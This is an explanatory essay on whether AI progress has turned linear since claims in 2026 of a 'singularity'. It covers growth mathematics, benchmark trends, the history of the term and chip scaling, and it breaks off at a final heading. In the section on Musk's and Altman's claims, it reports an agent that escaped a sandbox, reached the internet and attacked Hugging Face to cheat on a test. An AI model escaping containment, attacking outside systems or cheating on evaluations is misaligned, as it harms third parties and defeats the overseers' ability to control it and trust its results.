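# Has AI progress turned from exponential to linear since the claimed singularity?

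## What separates linear, exponential and explosive growth?

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and one of its co-founders, Elon Musk, both said that the world is now in the "singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). Yet since late 2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a leading single-number measure of AI ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, have risen roughly in a straight line. Has AI progress stopped being exponential?

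In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "very fast". In mathematics, it means growing by a fixed percentage in each period, which can be fast or slow. Savings that earn 1% a year grow exponentially, while the total output of a factory that makes a million screws every day grows linearly.

Linear growth adds the same amount each period, while exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Polynomial growth, which follows a power of time such as t² or t³, lies between the two. The amount added keeps rising, but the percentage growth keeps falling. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rises so steeply that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. S-shaped (sigmoid) growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows as it nears a ceiling.

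People use "linear", "exponential" and "explosive" to describe the growth of different things in AI. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run an AI system. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and the ECI combines dozens of benchmarks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models when it is released.

### One equation for four kinds of growth

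All of these except the S-curve come out of a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a positive constant. The exponent p sets how strongly A's current size affects its growth. Economists have long used this equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works through its cases in a study of how AI that helps to build better AI might develop.

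When p = 0, A^0 is 1 whatever A is, so there is no feedback. A grows linearly at a constant speed k, following A = A₀ + kt, where A₀ is the starting value.

With p between 0 and 1, a larger A grows faster, but less than proportionately. Moving the A terms to one side and integrating gives

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

so that in the long run A rises as time to the power 1/(1−p). For p = ½ that is t², quadratic growth. For p = 0.999 it is t^1000, which is extremely steep and which any exponential still overtakes in the end.

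With p = 1 the speed is proportional to the size, and the solution is the exponential A = A₀e^(kt).

Above p = 1 the integrated formula still holds, but 1−p is now negative, and it is easier to read upside down:

1/A^(p−1) = 1/A₀^(p−1) − (p−1)kt

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a finite time, when A becomes infinite. Smith and Moore derive the same result in the same way in teaching material for the Mathematical Association of America. If g is the initial annual growth rate, the curve diverges after 1/((p−1)g) years. Starting from 10% a year, that is 10 years for p = 2, 20 years for p = 1.5, and 100 years for p = 1.1.

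The best-known use of the p = 2 case is a faster-than-exponential model of world population that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues proposed in 1960. According to *A Toy Model Mechanism for Greater-Than-Exponential Human Population Growth*, later researchers showed that the hyperbola fits some ten thousand years of data quite well. Von Foerster called the date of divergence Doomsday and put it at 13 November 2026. The divergence did not happen, because population growth had begun to slow within about a decade of the paper. So a curve can fit a very long past and still fail as a forecast. People who use such models of AI generally take the infinite value as a sign that something outside the equation must take over before the date arrives.

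Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, although this equation doesn't allow it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a more general test, in which A diverges at a finite date only if the times it needs for each small gain, all the way to infinity, add up to a finite total. If the speed is A·log(A), slightly more than proportional to A, the total is infinite, and A grows as an exponential of an exponential without ever diverging. Similarly, a measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would look explosive, but if the pattern continued it would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence for a mathematical singularity.

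### Three quantities that start at 100

Suppose three quantities start at 100 and initially grow by 10 a year. The first keeps adding 10 each year. The second compounds at 10% a year. The third follows the equation with p = 2, which gives A = 1000/(10 − t).

| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 111 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 125 |
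| 5 | 150 | 161 | 200 |
| 8 | 180 | 214 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 236 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | diverged |

The three curves are far apart after ten years, but after two years the highest is only 4% above the lowest. Part of that gap depends on how the third curve's initial growth is set. Here it starts at a rate of 10 per year. If it instead gains exactly 10 over its first year, it reaches 122 in year two and diverges in year 11.

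Real measurements are rarely precise enough to detect such gaps. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro has an ECI score of 161.7, with a 90% range from about 159 to 165. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the six-point uncertainty about this one model equals about five months of progress.

More years of data help distinguish linear from exponential growth, but more growth helps most. The linear and exponential columns differ by under 1% when the quantity has risen by a fifth, and by 30% once the linear one has doubled. A record that covers only a fraction of a doubling is therefore usually not enough to distinguish them, whereas one that covers many doublings can be, even if it spans only a few years.

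### Doubling time and the logarithmic axis

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double, and how it changes is the quickest guide to the type of growth. In the exponential column, it stays at about 7.3 years. The linear quantity takes 10 years to go from 100 to 200, then 20 years to reach 400 and another 40 to reach 800. The hyperbolic quantity takes 5 years to double the first time, 2.5 the second and 1.25 the third. Because each interval is half the previous one, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, which is why the curve has an end date.

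A logarithmic axis makes the three kinds of growth easy to tell apart. Equal distances on it represent equal multiplications rather than equal additions, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400. The steepness of a curve therefore shows its percentage growth rate, which is kA^(p−1) in the equation. Exponential growth appears as a straight line because this rate is constant when p = 1. Linear growth flattens, because 10 a year is 10% of 100 but only 1% of 1,000. Hyperbolic growth curves upwards because its percentage growth rate rises as A grows.

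Whether a straight line shows linear or exponential growth therefore depends on the chart's axis. The usual ECI chart has an ordinary axis, so its straight line shows linear growth in index points. How much ability each point represents is a separate question, and Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not scale linearly with ECI.

### The S-curve, which can pass for either

Nothing physical grows exponentially for ever. The standard way to build in a limit is to subtract a term that starts out tiny and comes to dominate:

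dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The solution is the logistic curve, the most common S-curve, and K is its ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the second term has little effect. The percentage growth rate is still 99% of k when A is at 1% of the ceiling, and 90% of k when A is at 10%. Between those two points the quantity grows tenfold, and an observer with slightly noisy data would see exponential growth throughout.

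The speed peaks at half the ceiling, the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. From 30% to 70% of the ceiling, the speed stays at or above 84% of its peak, so this stretch looks linear on its own. An S-curve therefore appears to switch from exponential to linear growth before it levels off, and the reasonable version of the worry about AI is that its progress is following such a curve.

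*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes that case with data on time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, here 50%. METR had fitted an exponential to the time horizons since 2019, with a doubling time of seven months. The paper instead fits an S-curve to 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point falls in June 2025, and the models from September 2024 onwards lie on its nearly straight middle stretch.

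Their S-curve has a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the two fits minimised different errors. METR's minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, which treats early and late models more evenly. Theirs minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives almost all the weight to the few most recent models, whose horizons are by far the longest. They concede that the comparison is not fair, and that every curve was judged on the data it was fitted to. They claim only that the data alone cannot rule out either shape.

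They also offer a reason to expect an S-curve. Suppose a model's ability is the contribution of the base model multiplied by that of training in step-by-step reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The second takes off as the first levels off, so their product keeps climbing in a way that resembles an exponential. But with a fixed number of such technologies, the percentage growth rate drops each time one matures, so steady exponential growth needs new ones to keep arriving. Fitting curves can't show whether research will produce them. The two-part model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens while the exponential keeps climbing, so measurements after that date can help distinguish between them.

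### A change of slope or a change of shape

In the growth equation, a larger k makes growth faster without changing its type. Linear growth follows a steeper line, and exponential growth has a shorter doubling time, which is also a steeper line on a logarithmic axis. The shape of the curve changes only if p changes or growth meets a ceiling. News that progress has "accelerated" may refer to a larger k or a change in p, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

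The ECI is a good example of the first. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, first came out in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The pace more than doubled, but both trends are linear. The size and date of such a break depend on how one fits the trend lines. A separate Epoch AI analysis found a speed-up of 90% and placed it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

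A bend between two straight lines is also easy to mistake for a smooth upward curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the difference on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the early part of the record. It scored each curve's predictions for the following six months, then extended the record by one observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than measuring how closely each curve matches the data it was fitted to.

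On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. But several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. On WeirdML a single straight line fit best, but with only about a year of data from before reasoning models, the test had little power to detect a break. The acceleration looks solid for mathematics and programming, but its shape is uncertain. The choice of curve greatly affects the forecast, since one adds 14 points a year indefinitely while another, fitted to the same scores, rises to infinity.

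In the newest result, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the ECI, above the previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models but is "just one data point". The score could be a one-off jump, the start of a steeper line, or the first sign of an upward curve, and it will take several more releases to tell which. It is hard to reconcile with a general levelling-off in 2026, although Ge and colleagues projected a flattening in time horizons, which are a different measure.

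## What did "singularity" mean, and who says it has happened?

"Singularity" has no agreed definition. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, from ordinary acceleration to progress that becomes infinite. Some are forecasts about the shape of the progress curve, which measurements can support or undermine. Others concern what people will still be able to understand or control. Whether linear progress counts against Musk's and Altman's claims depends on which meaning they had in mind, and neither has made that clear.

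### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The word entered the discussion of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. This progress and these changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gave the subject one sentence, with no date and no mention of intelligent machines. He was paraphrasing, so the word may not have been von Neumann's.

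The only literal mathematical singularity in this history is the infinite human population in von Foerster's Doomsday equation of 1960, which assumed that a larger population cooperates better and so grows faster. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not expect an infinite population and used the equation as an attention-getting illustration. The percentage growth rate soon began to fall, but the population itself stayed near the curve for decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure from the curve at around 2000.

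I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed the mechanism that most discussions of AI now rely on. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

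Alan Turing had come close to the idea in 1951, when he suggested that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, and Good himself had described the runaway in 1959 (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the *Omni* passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints in its entry *Singularity*, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This concerned him partly as a writer, because he could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held progress back. He later distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both expected technology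 to make the future unknowable, but for Vinge the reason was the creation of something smarter than humans.

Ten years later, in his better-known essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Superhuman intelligence could come from AI, from large networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology, and the first three depended on hardware. He compared what would follow to the rise of humans among the animals. People can test ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster than natural selection, which works through trials in the world. Minds that ran such tests faster still would outpace humans as humans had outpaced other animals.

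Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, popularized the idea and gave it dates. In the questions and answers that accompany his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected the hardware and software for human-level AI by the end of the 2020s. He saw this as a precursor to the singularity itself, which he expected in 2045, after machines that redesign themselves had made technical progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He later told Science Friday, a radio programme, that he still expected the singularity in 2045, although human-level AI would probably arrive sooner than he had predicted.

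Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from arithmetic about hardware, which AI Impacts reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil put the capacity of all living human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the world's yearly spending on computing at a trillion dollars by 2030. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, so one year's new hardware would match the capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and a year's new hardware would have a billion times that capacity. Kurzweil considered only the second change profound enough to call the singularity. AI Impacts objected that it is unclear why the first would not be disruptive enough.

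By the same figures, Kurzweil's date depends on growth that is faster than exponential. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and he fitted them into 12 to 15 years, or one every five or six months. In 2005 he put the doubling time at about a year, and at that pace the 30 doublings would take until the 2060s.

### Three senses and the curve each predicts

Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, sorted most uses of "singularity" into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Sandberg arrived at nearly the same three groups in his survey. The mild forms of these schools support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong forms conflict. For example, someone who extends the trend in chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that people can still predict the future and that superhuman AI won't change the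 pace.

Accelerating change is mainly Kurzweil's sense of "singularity". He held that the power of technology grows exponentially, that the rate of growth also slowly rises, and that the same curve continues after the singularity. He chose 2045 as a point on this smooth curve. A lasting turn to linear growth at any date would contradict this sense. A short one might not, because Kurzweil also held that each method of computing eventually exhausts its potential and a new one then takes over. Progress could look linear for a while between the two.

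In Vinge's sense, the singularity is an event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. It doesn't require any particular curve beforehand, though Vinge expected acceleration. Nobody can predict in advance what the curve will look like after the event. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it will move, you would have to play as well as it does. But a weak player who cannot guess Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, an index of AI ability might stay predictable while the consequences did not. Even so, if a trend line still gives decent forecasts of next year's models, that is at least mild evidence that this kind of singularity has not yet arrived.

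Good's intelligence explosion is the strongest claim about the shape of progress. Until machines can do much of the design work, progress follows whatever curve human researchers can produce. It then accelerates until it reaches some physical limit. How sharply it accelerates depends on how long each generation of machines takes to design the next, which the argument doesn't specify. Suppose every generation is 10% better than the one before and the first takes a year to design.

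| Design time for each new generation | Resulting growth |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter than for the last | Infinite after ten years |
| The same | Exponential, at 10% a year |
| 5% longer | Roughly quadratic |
| 10% longer | Linear |
| 20% longer | Slower than linear |

If progress is linear, each 10% improvement takes longer than the last, even though the designers are better. This is possible because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, but it is the opposite of what Good expected.

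Yudkowsky described the condition for an explosion in terms of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers further improvements of similar size. If each one triggers 1.1 more on average, the process runs away. If each triggers 0.9, one original idea leads to ten improvements in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) before the chain dies out. If human researchers supply one original idea a month, the rate then settles at ten improvements a month, which is linear growth ten times as fast as without the feedback. A lasting linear trend would therefore count against an explosion, but it would not show that AI contributes nothing to AI research, because the feedback could be strong and still fall below the threshold of one.

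A linear trend is evidence against Good's claim only if machines already do a large share of the research, and only if equal steps on the measure reflect equal gains in ability, which may not be true of a benchmark index. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates feedback through better software from feedback through better chip technology and through building more chip factories. The software loop will probably come first, since training a new model takes much less time than building a factory. Even if a linear trend showed that the software loop was too weak to cause runaway progress alone, the three loops together might still be strong enough.

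None of the three senses implies a turn to linear growth. In a talk, Vinge (2005) described something very like it as a way the singularity could fail to happen. He imagined a law under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Every doubling of that power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponentially improving hardware would produce software that improves linearly. The symptoms he listed included large software projects that fail, demand for hardware that lags behind Moore's law, and software too poor to support radical research into new hardware.

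Two less common ideas in Sandberg's survey do fit a straight line. One defines the singularity as the inflection point of an S-curve, so under this definition we would expect a straight trend in 2026. Yudkowsky dismissed it as a definition without an argument. There is also no sign that Altman or Musk means that AI is about to slow down.

The other idea implies that a linear trend doesn't settle the matter, because machines could overtake humans at a steady pace, without an intelligence explosion. Human intelligence stays constant in this model, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises by the same amount each year. If the range between a dull person and a brilliant one is narrow, machines cross it quickly and keep improving. People would notice little for years and then a great deal at once.

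### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Altman made his first claim in June 2025, in his blog essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Zvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quotes and criticises the passage. Altman used Vinge's vocabulary, but the mechanism he described is closer to Good's. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarised it as several feedback loops: AI improves research, which leads to better AI and robots, which build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. The pace he described, with new abilities gradually becoming routine, sounds most like Kurzweil's smooth curve. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported that new research supported Altman. Research of that kind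 can show that a feedback loop exists, but saying that a takeoff has started also requires knowing how strong the loop is.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He told a company conference in May 2026 that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, which implies that most of the change is still to come. The phrase fits accelerating change and the early part of an intelligence explosion about equally well, and it is his judgement rather than evidence.

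Musk had made his claim in January 2026 and repeated it in July, when he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances in AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that he pointed to systems that had exceeded their supposed limits by hacking outside computers and solving open problems in mathematics. In the best-known hack, also in July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Musk did not say which sense of "singularity" he meant, but his examples suggest surprise and loss of control, which is closest to Vinge's sense. They are good evidence that AI has become very capable, but a list of achievements is weak evidence about whether progress is speeding up.

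Altman then said in a podcast interview, on the weekend of 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." As Quiroz-Gutierrez reports it, he based this mostly on a comparison with his own past. Ten years earlier, he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it. Now, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what would come next. This is a claim about how close superintelligence is, and linear progress could bring it just as close as explosive progress could.

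The idea of a gradual singularity predates Altman. In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", which might last less than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people could dispute. He counted Kurzweil among those who expected a soft takeoff. A soft takeoff looks much like ordinary technological progress while it is under way, so someone who claims to be living through one needs to name a measurement that would distinguish the two.

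### Objections to the claims

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, complained about this vagueness in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody making the claim had defined the word. He then went through several definitions and argued that none had been met. People can still switch AI off, so technology has not escaped human control. The merger of people and computers that Kurzweil predicted has not happened, and people can still see some way into the future. Companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. To test for Good's machine that surpasses everyone at everything, Marcus listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, including Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries. By his count in the summer of 2026, AI could do at most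 two.

The best reply is that Marcus tests for the end of the process, while Altman claims only that it is under way. Good's definition requires a machine that is superior at everything, but his argument uses only its ability to design better machines. An AI that excelled at AI research but wrote bad screenplays could still set off an intelligence explosion. The complaint about definitions is harder to answer.

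Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, granted that escaping a sandbox would be part of a singularity, but told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The Hugging Face agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. This is a good argument against citing the incident as a loss of control in Vinge's sense. It doesn't apply to Good's sense, because Good hoped for a docile machine and thought an obedient one would still produce the explosion. Vinge disagreed that it would be obedient, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

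Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the Hugging Face incident on bad security. He told Live Science that engineers routinely build secure sandboxes, and that he had helped design one for confidential data in Britain's health service. A badly built sandbox explains how the agent got out, but not how it was able to attack another company afterwards.

Crowcroft's more interesting argument is that self-improvement is not new. People have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and programmers have done so for as long as they have had compilers, the programs that translate their code for the machine. The reply is that a compiler carries out a design that a person has already settled, whereas Good's loop requires the machine to do the designing as well. Crowcroft accepted that the point at which AI improves mainly by coding and optimising itself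 is "certainly a thing slowly arriving", so he disagrees with Altman mostly about speed, which people can measure.

### Why every point on an exponential looks like a turning point

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". The feeling that we have reached a critical moment is therefore not evidence that we have.

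A quantity that doubles every year was at 3% of today's level five years ago and will be at 32 times today's level in five years, so the past looks flat and the future looks nearly vertical. Both figures would be the same if we measured from a date ten years earlier or later. In the notation of the growth equation, A(t + s) = A(t)e^(ks), so the ratio between two moments depends only on the time s between them and not on the date t. Every year also adds as much as all earlier years put together, so the latest year is not exceptional for doing so.

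Charts strengthen the illusion. On an ordinary axis scaled to fit the latest value, the curve seems to run along the bottom and then turn a sharp corner upwards near the right-hand edge. In a chart redrawn ten years later, the old corner is part of the flat section and a new one appears ten years further on. On a logarithmic axis, the curve has no corner.

Seth's observer sees a turning point on an exponential curve that has none. Kurzweil had warned of the opposite mistake. A short stretch of an exponential looks straight, so people who judge by recent experience expect change to continue at its present rate rather than speed up.

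The calm of daily life also doesn't prove whether the singularity has happened. The Week reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon and everything seems the same. He saw the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but thought that present systems could not keep learning on the job.

Seth's argument holds exactly for exponential growth but is weaker for other curves. Linear growth brings the same gain in the next five years as in the last five, so it looks no steeper in one direction than in the other. An S-curve has a turning point, and hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, which an observer can predict from the shrinking doubling times. The best reply to Seth is therefore that someone could identify a singularity without hindsight. They could do so by showing that doubling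 times are shortening in a measure that tracks real ability, whereas Musk and Altman offered examples and impressions.

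## Has the doubling of chip performance ended?

Vinge and Kurzweil both relied on the steady improvement of computer chips to predict when the singularity would come. Part of that improvement has ended. The clock speed of processors, which once doubled every few years, has barely risen since about 2005. The number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, has kept doubling roughly every two years on the largest chips, though manufacturers now achieve this partly by joining two pieces of silicon. The computation that AI chips provide per dollar still doubles about every two years, but some of the methods behind that gain will not work again.

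### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, described the trend in terms of cost in a magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). An integrated circuit holds many components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its packaging over more of them, so each one costs less. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, so beyond a certain number of components, the cost of each working one rises again.

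In 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. Moore estimated that this number had doubled every year and saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall 90% by 1970.

Moore had very little data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four real points in Moore's chart, for circuits of 8, 16, 32 and 64 components between 1962 and 1965. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, slowed his forecast to a doubling about every two years at an engineering conference, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. People now call this version Moore's law.

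Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, not their speed. WikiChip, a reference site on chips, lists performance and clock frequency among the things people wrongly think the law covers. The mistake is understandable because clock speeds rose along with transistor counts for about thirty years.

### Why smaller transistors once ran faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by the same factor and lower the voltage to match. A switching transistor uses power

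P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose every dimension shrinks to 70% of its old size. The transistor then takes up half the area. Its capacitance and voltage also fall to 70%, and because it switches faster, the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Its power becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Half the power in half the area produces the same heat per square millimetre as before.

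Manufacturers could therefore fit twice as many transistors on a chip and run them 40% faster without using more power. For example, Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* reports that the smallest features of Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 were six micrometres across, and that those of the Pentium 4 were more than 30 times smaller by 2000. At that size, about 900 times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each one is faster.

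The weak point was voltage. A transistor turns off when the voltage controlling it drops below a threshold, but a little current leaks through even then. Lowering the supply voltage means lowering the threshold too, and each cut of roughly a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage by about ten. By around 2005 the leakage was so large that manufacturers could no longer reduce voltage in step with size. Without that reduction, the same shrink has very different effects:

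| After one shrink to 70% | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed, clock 40% faster | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Heat per square millimetre | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

If the heat output of chips per square millimetre doubles with every generation, they soon become impossible to cool. Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 for this reason, and the industry switched to putting several slower processor cores on each chip. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) argued that what people expected of Moore's law had quietly ended around 2005, which is right for clock speed.

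### Six measures of chip progress

The other measures slowed by different amounts. The table compares their doubling times. Several of the recent figures are rough because they come from a few products.

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2 years (1971–2024) | 3 years (2024–2026) |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2.2 years (1994–2002) | 4 years (2022–2026) |
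| Clock speed | 2.7 years (1971–2004) | About 30 years |
| Speed on a single task | Under 2 years (until about 2003) | 7 years or more (2010s) |
| Transistors per dollar | 1.5 years (Moore's forecast for 1965–1970) | 7 years (Nvidia AI chips, 2016–2025) |
| Computation per unit of energy | 1.6 years (until the 2000s) | 2 to 3 years |

**Transistors per chip.** Intel's 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia says its newest AI chip, Rubin, has 336 billion. Rubin is already in mass production. Park (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24 in December that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or more than 72,000 chips at 72 per rack. From the 4004 to Rubin, the transistor count grew by a factor of 146 million, which is 27 doublings in 55 years, or about one every two years, as Moore forecast in 1975. Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation,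 had 208 billion transistors in 2024, which gives 26 doublings in 53 years and the same average.

This agreement with Moore depends on what counts as a chip. Rubin has two dies, separate pieces of silicon that a fast connection joins into one package. Each die is about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, roughly 860 square millimetres, while the 4004 measured 12. So one of the 27 doublings came from adding the second die, and six came from larger dies. The other 20 came from packing transistors more tightly, at an average of 2.8 years per doubling. A more generous count would include the memory in the same package, which adds 2.5 trillion transistors according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* and would bring the total to 30 doublings.

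The latest step was slower than the average. Rubin has about 62% more transistors than Blackwell, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, and arrived about two years later. At that pace, doubling takes almost three years.

**Density.** Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates the area of a transistor by multiplying the smallest spacing between wires by the smallest spacing between transistor gates. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002. The doubling has since slowed. Nvidia's 2022 H100 has 80 billion transistors on a single die of nearly the maximum size, and each Rubin die has 168 billion, so the latest doubling took about four years.

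TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, builds Rubin on a 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. "3-nanometre" is a label for the generation and no longer the size of any part. TSMC began mass production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and advertises that it fits about 15% more transistors in the same area than the 3-nanometre generation. Five steps of that size would double the density. Power use falls by more, 25–30% at the same speed.

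Processor clock speeds rose from 0.74 megahertz in the Intel 4004 of 1971 to 3,800 megahertz in the fastest Pentium 4 of 2004, which is about 12 doublings in 33 years. The fastest desktop processors now run at around 6,000 megahertz, less than one further doubling in two decades.

Speed on a single task held up somewhat better than clock speed, because engineers still found ways to finish more instructions in each clock tick after they could no longer shorten the tick. Even so, growth in single-task speed fell from about 50% a year in the 1990s to around 10% or less in the 2010s. Adding cores helps only with work that a program can divide among them. Neural network training can be divided this way, which is why the end of Dennard scaling has affected AI much less than ordinary software.

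**Cost.** Good public figures for the cost of making a transistor are scarce, but selling prices give some idea. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the launch price of Nvidia's best AI chip at $5,700 in 2016, for the P100, and $34,000 in 2022, for the H100. The P100 had 15.3 billion transistors and the H100 had 80 billion, so the price per billion transistors rose slightly, from about $370 to $425.

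The price per transistor has fallen since then. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 after inflation, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, and has nearly 14 times as many transistors. A dollar therefore buys about 2.5 times as many transistors as it did nine years earlier. These prices include Nvidia's profit and a growing amount of memory, so manufacturing costs may have fallen faster. Still, a 2.5-fold drop in nine years is much slower than the tenfold drop in five years that Moore forecast in 1965.

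**Energy.** The amount of computation per unit of energy once doubled about every 1.6 years. For AI chips, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found a rate that doubles efficiency every 2.1 years. Epoch AI's newer overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a rate between the two for whole supercomputers, whose performance per watt grew by 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Energy efficiency is growing more slowly than it once did, but still exponentially.

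### How fast AI chips are improving

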